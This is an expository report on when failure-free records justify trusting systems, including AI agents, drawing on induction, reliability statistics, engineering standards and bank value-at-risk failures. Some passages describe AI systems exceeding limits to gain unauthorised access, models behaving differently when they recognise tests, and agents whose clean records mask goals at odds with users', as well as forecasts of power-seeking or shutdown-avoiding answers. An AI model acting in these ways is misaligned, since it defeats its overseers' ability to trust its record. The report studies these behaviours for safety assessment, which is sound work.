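# Incident-free track records before a regime change, and when they justify trust in AI

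## The argument from an incident-free record

A track record is what people have observed of a system's failures and successes over a stated amount of use. When the record contains no failures, people tend to conclude that the system is safe and will not fail. Reasoning from observed cases to ones nobody has seen yet is called induction. A well-known example of induction failing comes from the chapter "On Induction" in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Until that day, the man had brought food every time he came, so the chicken had a flawless record to go on. Russell's point was that repetition causes animals and people to expect more of the same, but whether it gives them a good reason to do so is a separate question.

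In *The Fourth Quadrant*, the essayist and former derivatives trader Nassim Taleb (2008) replaced the chicken with a turkey that has a statistical department. Humans feed the turkey for 1,000 days, and each day the department becomes more confident that humans care about turkeys. Its confidence is greatest on the evening of day 1,000, and on day 1,001 the humans kill the turkey. Taleb had bankers in mind. A friend of his had bought a package of subprime loans (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) because "30 years of history show that the trade is safe", and had found the argument unanswerable.

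The turkey's 1,000 days of meals did little to show whether the farmer was fond of it or fattening it for sale. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to that observation. Both hypotheses make the next day's meal all but certain, so each meal multiplies the odds by about 1. A turkey that began at 9 to 1 in favour of fondness is still at about 9 to 1 after 1,000 days. The meals do count against a third hypothesis, a forgetful farmer who skips every other day, so the turkey learns something, but not whether it will be sold. Taleb calls the general difficulty the inverse problem. People observe events but never the process behind them, and many different processes fit the same past events but lead to different future ones.

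### Incidents, exposure and regimes

Here, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside what its operators permitted. This is wider than the OECD definition cited in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which requires harm. The paper mentions recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI systems exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A day on which this happens should not count as incident-free, even if no one was harmed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by chance did not.

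Exposure is the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. The unit may be days, miles, sessions or actions, depending on the system, and the choice matters. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, gives the example of software with a self-test routine for catching hardware faults. If no hardware fault occurs during the operating period, the routine's exposure is zero, even if the machine has run for years, and IEC (2000) does not allow the manufacturer to treat the routine as proven by use.

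A regime is a period in which the process producing outcomes stays roughly the same. A regime change is a shift in that process, after which earlier frequencies no longer hold. The last morning was a regime change for the chicken, though the farmer may have followed a single plan since the egg hatched. Whether a break is a surprise therefore depends on what the observer knows. Russell makes a similar point in *On Induction*, where probability is always relative to certain data. A man who has seen only white swans may soundly judge it probable that all swans are white. If he then learns that colour varies a great deal within many animal species, he should be less confident, even though he has not seen a black swan. Similarly, the chicken would have learned more about its future from one fact about the poultry trade than from any number of further feedings.

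The two standard examples of calm records come from finance. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects its portfolio to exceed on only a small stated share of days, such as 1%. Banks commonly estimate it from past price movements, so a calm past produces a low estimate. The Great Moderation was a fall in the volatility of output and inflation in the United States and other rich economies that lasted from the mid-1980s until the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Taleb complained that hidden risks had been growing throughout this period.

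An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that an agent pursues goals with little to no human oversight, which is why the people who deploy one rely heavily on its past behaviour.

### Six premises and a conclusion

The argument "It has not failed, so it will not fail" depends on several unstated assumptions, and we need to state them before we can assess it. Suppose an online retailer runs an AI customer-service agent that answers messages, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $100. It has run for a year and held 400,000 conversations, and the retailer knows of no incident. The managers now want to rely on it for another year, and perhaps for more than refunds. Their full argument is as follows.

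1. **Exposure:** there were enough chances to fail. The agent held 400,000 conversations, but if only sixty customers ever asked it to send a refund to a different bank account, it had sixty chances to fall for that fraud.
2. **Coverage:** the record samples the conditions ahead. A year of late parcels and wrong sizes contains nothing like the week after a product recall.
3. **Steady precautions:** the calm has not led people to take more risk or drop checks. In January a supervisor read every refund above $50, and by December, since none had ever been wrong, the supervisor read none.
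4. **Detection:** someone would have seen a failure. A customer whom the agent wrongly tells that a warranty has expired may simply give up, and the log then shows a closed case.
5. **Unconditional good conduct:** the system did not behave well only because someone watched it or because it lacked the means to do harm. The agent leaked no card numbers in a year in which it had no access to card numbers.
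6. **Same system:** what people trust next is what they observed. In month thirteen the supplier replaces the model underneath, and the agent keeps its name and its reputation.

Conclusion: the system will probably go on without incident, or with incidents no more frequent than the record allows.

Each premise rules out another explanation for the lack of incidents, or a reason it might not last. With enough exposure, luck becomes a poor explanation for the empty incident log. Reliable detection means the log isn't empty just because nobody could have noticed and recorded incidents. If the system's good conduct was unconditional, the low failure rate is due to the system itself and not to supervision or restrictions on what it could do. These premises explain the past record, but to expect the same low rate next year, the managers also need the conditions, the people and the system to stay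 the same in the relevant ways. If none of them has changed, the managers have no particular reason to expect a different rate.

### Why the argument is often a good one

Most everyday trust has this form. A passenger who knows nothing about an office lift's cables is still right to trust it, because all six premises hold. The lift has made many thousands of trips with loads like today's, an inspector still checks it, someone would have noticed a fall, it does not run better when watched, and it is the same lift as yesterday. In *On Induction*, Russell went further, holding that all our conduct rests on associations that have worked in the past, including our expectations that bread will nourish us and that we will fall if we step off a roof.

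The six premises do not address a deeper doubt about induction. Russell argued that experience can neither prove nor disprove the principle of induction, because every argument from past to future already assumes it. He still thought we know the principle, and *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* examines on what basis we could. This report can set the doubt aside because it applies to bread and sunrises as much as to banks and software, so, unlike the six premises, it gives no reason to distrust one record more than another.

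Engineers arrived at much of the list on their own. IEC 61508 has guidance for software that has a long operating history but no formal verification. A manufacturer may add up failure-free hours from several sites only if the new installation uses the identical software version and receives a similar range of inputs, there is an effective system for reporting and documenting failures, and the hours suffice for the level of safety the manufacturer wants to claim. These are the premises of same system, coverage, detection and exposure under other names. IEC also warns that a proven history will rarely suffice as the only evidence.

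Understandably, those conditions do not require a system to behave equally well when nobody is watching, since a pressure controller does not behave better while an inspector is in the room. This cannot be assumed of AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so a clean test result may partly reflect the model's recognising the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which proposes ways to measure how dependably agents perform, warns that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals at odds with what its users intend. Such an agent would build up an excellent record until its goals required different actions from the ones its users wanted.

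People rely on this argument where the stakes are high. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Loebl (2013) recalls a case from work for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company and its partner argued that their software should be allowed in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl had to find out whether the regulator should accept this argument. Even four or five decades without a failure do not show how often the software had faced an emergency, whether the new reactors would make the same demands on it, or who had been looking for failures.

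The AI version of this argument usually involves a new model whose predecessors behaved well. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it to illustrate inductive reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In their scenario, two earlier versions of a language model have served safely in production for over a year. The new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. Lee and colleagues add that such confidence depends on how well the test conditions represent and cover real use, and that induction cannot guarantee future behaviour. It seems at least as serious a problem that the new model has no production record of its own, so the inference relies on the benchmarks to show that it resembles its predecessors in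 the ways that matter.

### Why one false premise can defeat it

The argument needs all six premises, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. If nobody would notice a wrongly refused warranty claim, more years without a reported incident add no evidence about how warranty claims are handled. Doubts about the premises also add up. A manager who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 53% sure that all six hold (0.9^6). This figure is only a rough guide because real doubts are rarely independent. A busy season, for example, may bring unfamiliar customers, tired supervisors and a hurried software update in the same week.

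If a premise of the argument is false, the record no longer supports the conclusion that the system is safe, though the system may still be safe and other evidence may support that conclusion. In Russell's sunrise example, someone who doubts that past sunrises are enough to predict the next one can rely on the laws of motion, which many other observations support. Where there is no such additional support, Taleb puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety, just as a person can refuse to play Russian roulette without evidence that the gun is loaded.

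In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, the safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2013) uses a hypothetical case to show how the link between a past record and a new use can break unnoticed. A supplier makes a temperature sensor for industrial plants. One version of its software has run on 100 sensors for up to a year, a little over half a million hours in total, without a dangerous failure. A new customer can tolerate one such failure in 100,000 hours, and the record is long enough to support a claim that the software meets that limit. The sensors' specification covers the new plant's conditions. An assessor finds the intended use "sufficiently similar" to the old one, which is all that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires.

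The air in the old plants stayed at around 100°C. It rarely reached 500°C, and when it did, the operators shut the plant down, which restarted the sensor's software. The new plant runs at 500°C for a few hours every day. The supplier has also had to fit newer auxiliary chips, which send error signals more readily at that temperature. Sometimes four signals arrive together, and the third such burst overflows the software's small error log and stops the sensor. This now happens about once every two weeks, more than 250 times the rate the customer can tolerate. The flaw did not show up in half a million hours of use in the old plants because the software always restarted before the log could overflow.

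The record of Ladkin's supplier had enough exposure but lacked coverage. The new chips also made the system slightly different, and the component that broke was the logger, which the supplier relied on to learn of failures. The supplier then repairs the software, verifies it with great care, and eventually collects another half a million clean hours, this time in hot plants with the new chips. The next customer has the same kind of plant but can accept only one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing that the system meets this limit takes about three million clean hours, so even though the supplier has done everything right, it has to tell the customer to come back in two or three years.

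## How much a run without failures can prove

Ladkin's supplier needs about three million clean hours to show that its sensor fails at most once in a million hours. The factor of three comes from a calculation that applies to other failure-free records too. Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on each occasion, independently of the others. The probability of n occasions in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A long clean run would be unlikely if p were large, so the run is evidence against large values of p. Assessors commonly rule out any value that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely, and the largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that the 95% upper bound on the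 failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without failure.

The retailer's agent held 400,000 conversations without a known incident, which puts an upper bound of about 7.5 per million conversations on its failure rate. But if only sixty customers tried to send a refund to a different bank account, the upper bound on that fraud's success rate is about 5%. The turkey's 1,000 safe days are consistent with a daily risk of death as high as 0.3%, which would give it about a one in three chance of surviving another year.

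Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. Calculating that probability requires first deciding how likely the various failure rates were before the run began.

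### The odds of another clean run

The simplest such starting point, or prior, is to treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next m trials are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^m under those weights:

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

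If m equals n, this is just over one half, so a run without failures gives about even odds of another run as long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same result for systems that run continuously. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). For that chance to be at least 95%, t can be no more than one-nineteenth of t₀, which is about 19 days after a year without failure.

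The uniform prior is hard to defend as a description of what anyone believes. It makes a system as likely to fail less than half the time as more than half the time, and no sensible company would put a system into service if it failed more than half the time. The prior does show how much a clean record can establish without other evidence, and the 95% upper bound it gives on the failure rate almost exactly matches the rule of three.

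Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in one million sessions and finds no failure. The rule of three bounds the failure rate at about 3 per million. At 100 million sessions a day in general use, that bound allows up to 300 failures a day. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the first full day passes without a failure is about 1%. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean sessions. General use would supply that many in three days, but the public would bear the risk during that time, and the sessions would count as evidence only if someone checked them well enough to know that they were clean.

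### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose failure could kill people. Rules for civil aircraft require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours of flight without such a failure to show that the rate is that low.

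Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it fails would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one fails would take 114 years. That one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

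Developers can fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but the improvement slows as testing continues. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are fixed early, leaving many that rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend of improvement for six experimental programs, the projected time to expose the last fault that mattered ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

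They did find one kind of system that avoids the problem. If a program receives one input a month in service and a tester can try ten a second, about 16 days of testing is enough. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs every second. Some uses of AI agents are closer to the monthly case, since a developer can simulate more emergencies in an afternoon than an agent would meet in years. It is then hard to know whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

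The best-known application of the rule of three is to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance they say driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. If the cars do kill people at about the human rate, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries in the US are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would support a claim to match that rate. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million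 miles when the report came out, and Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had passed 20 million by the time Zhao, Salako and colleagues published *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

Specialists in software safety had reached the same conclusion for aircraft more than twenty years earlier. Ladkin (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), writing on an engineers' mailing list, was disappointed that the RAND report cites neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini. In the same discussion, Strigini (quoted in Jones, 2025) defended RAND's conclusion, provided that the car and the way people use it stay the same and that miles driven without an accident are the only evidence of safety.

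### Adding what the assessor already knew

Assessors usually have other evidence, such as simulations, inspections of the design, or experience with similar systems. A Bayesian assessor can in principle include all of it in the prior. But a record with no failures contains so little information that the prior largely determines the answer. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion gave the system a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test contributed almost nothing. The other priors they tried were no better.

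Assessors can also mislead themselves without noticing. Bayes' rule needs a distribution that gives a probability for every range of failure rates, and people tend to pick one that is mathematically convenient. Its shape then implies beliefs that they never held and could not justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids this by requiring only the few beliefs that an assessor can defend and assuming the worst about everything else. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the driverless-car problem in a three-step calculation.

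1. **State the partial beliefs.** A company wants its car to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded, perhaps because a simple safety system, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, will stop the car if the main software goes wrong. The assessor has no view on how bad the car might be if the company has failed.
2. **Find the worst prior that fits.** Infinitely many distributions agree with those beliefs, and the method selects the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. With no deaths in testing, it puts the whole 90% exactly at the company's goal, the highest rate that still meets it. The other 10% goes just above the human death rate, where the car is too dangerous to accept but as hard as possible to tell from a safe one.
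3. **Update on the clean miles.** The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1. Each clean mile raises them very slightly, since a safe car is a little more likely than a dangerous one to get through it. After n miles the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the company's goal. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles.

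An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, and it takes 476 million miles to multiply those odds by the required 171. RAND's 275 million is almost exactly what someone who starts at even odds would need under this method. That figure is too strict for an assessor with good grounds for confidence and too lenient for one with good grounds for doubt, even though it can look neutral.

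The initial 90% therefore saves about 200 million miles of driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be safe after long use, counting only those that had passed similar checks. For a new kind of AI system, there may be few similar systems to count. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the company's original goal, no matter how many miles the car drives without a failure, because the assessor expressed no belief about rates below that goal.

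Prior assessments can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025) showed in a workshop talk how much such doubt matters. Suppose a safety analysis concludes that the probability of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, but the analysts are only 90% sure of their work, and if they are wrong the probability could be one in a hundred. They should then use a probability of 90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. A few hundred missions without a mishap would reduce it considerably, because a system that has a mishap once in a hundred missions would probably have had one by then.

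### Widening use in stages

Many operators already start small, wait to see whether anything goes wrong, and then expand. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) examine how much confidence this policy deserves. They aim to show a high probability of no mishap over a limited amount of further use, which is a more modest target than proving that the long-run accident rate is tiny. They call the amount of further use that keeps the risk within an agreed limit the confidence horizon. Each stretch of operation without a mishap extends the horizon and so permits more operation, which can extend it again.

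Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous flaw, and assumes the worst about the other 10%. After a clean run of any length, the chance of another clean run as long is at least 97%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. An operator who accepts a 5% risk at each stage can then allow about three times as much use in the next stage as in the whole record so far, compared with a nineteenth as much under the uniform prior. The first stage is the hardest to justify, because before the system has run at all, the worst case is a 10% chance of an immediate mishap. A careful operator would therefore run that stage where a mishap can do little damage.

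The horizon is measured in use rather than calendar time, and Bishop and colleagues show that an expanding fleet reaches it much sooner than a fleet of constant size would. The difference is extreme for software. If the agent in the earlier example collected its million clean sessions in a pilot of 10,000 a day for 100 days, the 90% assessor's horizon is about three million sessions, which full traffic of 100 million a day would use up in 45 minutes. Three more stages, each about three times as large as everything before it, would extend the horizon to two days of full traffic. Many companies would find this slow, and most would want to update the model along the way, which raises the separate problem of whether the old sessions still count.

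The calculation can be only as reliable as the log it uses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by braking for no reason or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre go ahead. In the paper's example, a detailed log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind, while a coarse log would record only the total of four. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions from coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to make cautious assumptions about the missing detail.

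They also describe a difficulty with any system that has a safeguard around it. If a car's monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, someone still has to reconstruct what the car would have done to tell whether braking was necessary. Similarly, when a filter blocks an AI agent's dangerous command, the record doesn't show what would have happened without the filter. Any failures that nobody recorded are a further gap.

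### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, but the rule of three would still hold if the recorded sessions were random draws from all the work the model will ever do. Real sessions are clustered. Suppose a thousand business customers each run one fixed task a thousand times, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the task. The record is then closer to a thousand trials than a million, and the bound is about 3 per thousand tasks. Future failures will cluster too. A trick that gets past one copy will get past all of them, so a model can go months without an incident and then have thousands in a week once the trick spreads.

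Engineers once hoped to get around shared flaws by having separate teams write different versions of a program and letting the versions vote. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this helped much less in experiments than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too. Copies of a single model are even less diverse than programs written by separate teams.

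*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when an assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent, continued testing without failure can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. In some of the paper's scenarios this happens, and a few failures would have been more reassuring than none. Suppose there are two hypotheses about an agent. Under the first, it fails independently in one session in 100,000. Under the second, it fails in 1% of sessions over its lifetime, but all the failures come in a single long spell, so any given stretch of a million sessions has a 99% chance of missing them. A million clean sessions are then more than 20,000 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, even though the second describes a much worse agent. A few scattered failures would have ruled out the second hypothesis. Salako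 and Zhao add that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, so an assessor has to check how much the assumption affects the conclusion in each case.

Even when trials are independent, they may not all have the same chance of failure. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure probability is rarely adequate for components that rely on machine learning, because their performance depends so much on the situation. A camera system, for example, is more likely to miss a pedestrian in heavy rain. Their method divides the conditions of use into situations and keeps a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each. When they tried it on software that detects people and vehicles in road images, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that one overall figure did not show.

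### Extrapolating from a small test

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. Tests of a language model can provide more information, because its answers to the same request can vary. It might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once, so a single test would almost certainly record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each request produces a particular bad behaviour, including requests that seemed to pass. They plot the ten highest probabilities in the test set on a scale where extreme value theory predicts a straight line, then extend the line to estimate the highest probability among many more requests.

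Jones and colleagues tested their method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests, instead of only the most dangerous few, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the most serious errors here because they give a developer false reassurance. The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 90,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by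 5 percentage points on average. They also found that a harmful answer can become likely across enough requests, even when no single request often produces one.

Forecasts of this kind improve on counting passes because they can warn developers before anything has gone wrong. But they reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and Jones and colleagues note that deployed models handle billions of requests a day. They expect the trend to continue, but did not test it as far as the six orders of magnitude between a thousand requests and a billion. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. And a developer has to choose in advance which behaviour to measure, so the method can't forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

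### What a failure would cost

Even a perfect estimate of how often a system fails doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. The retailer's 400,000 clean conversations are consistent with up to about three failures in the next 400,000. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to $100, three failures cost at most $300. If the managers also let it export the customer database, and one leak would cost $5 million, three failures could cost $15 million. The clean record is the same in both cases. It contains no losses from which to estimate the size of a future one, so the managers have to work that out from what the agent can access.

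Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that nobody has to rely on software being almost perfect. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which a plant's designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. If the plant needs to be safer than that, the designers have to add separate protection. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

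## Value-at-risk models and records drawn from one regime

The rule of three holds only while conditions stay the same, no matter how many clean trials go into it. In 2007, conditions moved outside what the records covered for many of the world's largest banks at once. The banks had thousands of days of data and a numerical forecast for each day, and their regulators counted the misses. Few operators of risky systems have records this easy to check.

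### How a bank calculates VaR

Large banks began using value-at-risk in the early 1990s. The most common method is historical simulation. Three of the five large US banks studied in O'Brien and Szerszen's *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014) used its standard form.

1. **List today's holdings.** The bank records what it owns at the close of business and how the value of each holding depends on interest rates, share prices, exchange rates and other market prices. A large bank may track several thousand of these.
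2. **Replay the past.** The bank takes a window of past days, usually between one and five years. For each day in the window, it works out what today's holdings would have gained or lost if prices had moved as they did on that day.
3. **Rank the results** from the largest loss to the largest gain.
4. **Apply the cut-off.** The 99% VaR is the loss that only 1% of the days exceed. A three-year window has about 750 trading days, so the VaR is roughly the eighth-largest loss.

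If the eighth-largest loss is $40 million, the bank reports a VaR of $40 million and expects to lose more than that on two or three days a year. The sizes of the seven larger losses don't affect the VaR, which would be the same whether the worst loss was $60 million or $6 billion.

Historical simulation has two advantages: it uses the bank's current holdings, and it does not assume that gains and losses follow a bell curve. But it treats tomorrow's price movements as a random draw from the window, so a movement unlike any in the window effectively has zero probability.

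### The Basel back-test

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, agreed in 1996 that banks could use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. The requirement was normally three times the ten-day VaR. This gave banks a reason to report a low VaR, so the Committee added a check in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, a bank compares its one-day VaR with its actual result for each of the last 250 trading days and counts the exceedances, the days on which it lost more than the VaR. An accurate 99% model should have 2.5 exceedances on average over 250 days.

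| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier for capital |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

The Committee used three zones because 250 days are too few to separate good models from bad ones. An accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more exceedances in a year. A model that understates risk, so that losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, still has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone. The test penalises only too many exceedances, so it treats a bank with none like a bank with four.

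The Committee warned of a more basic weakness in the method. All VaR models rely on the past, so none is immune to a change in how markets behave. After a "major regime shift", even an accurate model might produce ten exceedances in a short time, all for the same reason. A supervisor could then simply ask the bank to update its model quickly, though the Committee wanted this to be extremely rare. A back-test can therefore reveal a regime change once losses have started, but a green result beforehand gives little indication of whether one is coming.

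Supervisors still use the test. The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Application guidance*, effective from December 2019, includes a back-testing framework. According to *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4*, the Swiss bank UBS had four exceedances in 2021, and a fifth within 12 months would have raised its multiplier.

### A clean decade with a crisis still to come

Suppose the daily returns on a portfolio follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1% in calm years and 4% in crisis years. On a bell curve, 1% of outcomes are losses of more than 2.33 standard deviations, so a bank that has seen only calm years calculates a 99% VaR of 2.33%. In a crisis year, that loss is only 0.58 standard deviations, so the portfolio loses more than the VaR on about 28% of days, or about 70 days a year instead of the expected 2.5.

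If every year has an independent 3% chance of being a crisis year, the probability of ten calm years in a row is 0.97^10, or about 74%. The bank would usually pass its back-tests over such a decade, because its model describes calm days accurately. The record contains 2,500 days, but only ten observations of whether a year brings a crisis. At the 95% level, ten calm years rule out only a yearly crisis probability above about 26%. They also raise the odds that crises have stopped, relative to a continuing 3% chance each year, by a factor of only about 1.4.

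Once a crisis starts, the model adjusts slowly because calm days still fill most of the window. With a three-year window, the VaR would rise from 2.33% to only about 2.7% after a month of crisis and 4.7% after three months. An accurate VaR for crisis days would be 9.3%.

Even knowing the true probability of a crisis would not help the bank much. If its data included crisis days in the right proportion, 3% of the total, its 99% VaR would be about 2.8%. Losses would exceed that on 1% of days in the long run, as they should, but on about 24% of the days in a crisis. A VaR can therefore be accurate on average over decades and still be far too low in every crisis.

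The example understates the danger of a long calm because it keeps the chance of a crisis at 3% however long the calm lasts. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, found that crises become more likely after a long period of unusually low volatility.

### Too few exceedances, then too many

Before 2007, studies of banks' VaR mostly found that it was too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) examined six large US banks in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* Losses exceeded VaR less often than the models implied, but the exceedances clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Manganelli (2001) called the models "very inaccurate" in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*.

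Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found an even larger gap between expected and actual exceedances at Canada's six largest banks. Over 7,354 daily results, accurate 99% models would have produced about 74 exceedances, but there were two. The researchers thought the banks were extremely cautious and also underestimated how often losses in one business would coincide with gains in another.

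The models looked cautious partly because of how banks kept the record. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profit figures that included fees and commissions. VaR covers only changes in the value of what the bank holds, whereas fees usually add income every day. A bank that loses $45 million on its holdings and earns $10 million in fees records a loss of $35 million, so its loss appears to be within a VaR of $40 million. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that fee income could hide faults in a model.

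O'Brien and Szerszen followed their five banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. Before then, the banks' losses almost never exceeded VaR. Their average VaR was roughly twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days, which could easily have passed for a comfortable safety margin. After June 2007, losses at three of the banks exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days, and their average VaR was only 40% to 70% of what it should have been. At the other two, losses exceeded VaR on 5% and 10% of days, and average VaR was at most 30% of what it should have been.

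Over the whole period, the exceedance rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%. A back-test based only on the total number of exceedances would have shown little wrong with their models, although almost all the exceedances came during the crisis.

Some of this was avoidable. O'Brien and Szerszen tried a model that re-estimates volatility every day and gives more weight to recent results. It had fewer exceedances in the crisis than the banks' own models, and they did not cluster, though they still occurred on more than 1% of days. But such a model responds only after volatility has risen, when the bank already holds the positions that are losing money. Comparing several models beforehand would not have given much warning either. *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) found that different risk models produce similar estimates in calm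 periods and disagree in turbulent ones.

The counts at individual banks for the third quarter of 2007 come from a trade news report, *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. The last column shows how many exceedances an accurate model would produce in a quarter.

| Bank | VaR level | First half of 2007 | Third quarter of 2007 | Expected per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0 | 16 | 0.6 |
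| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

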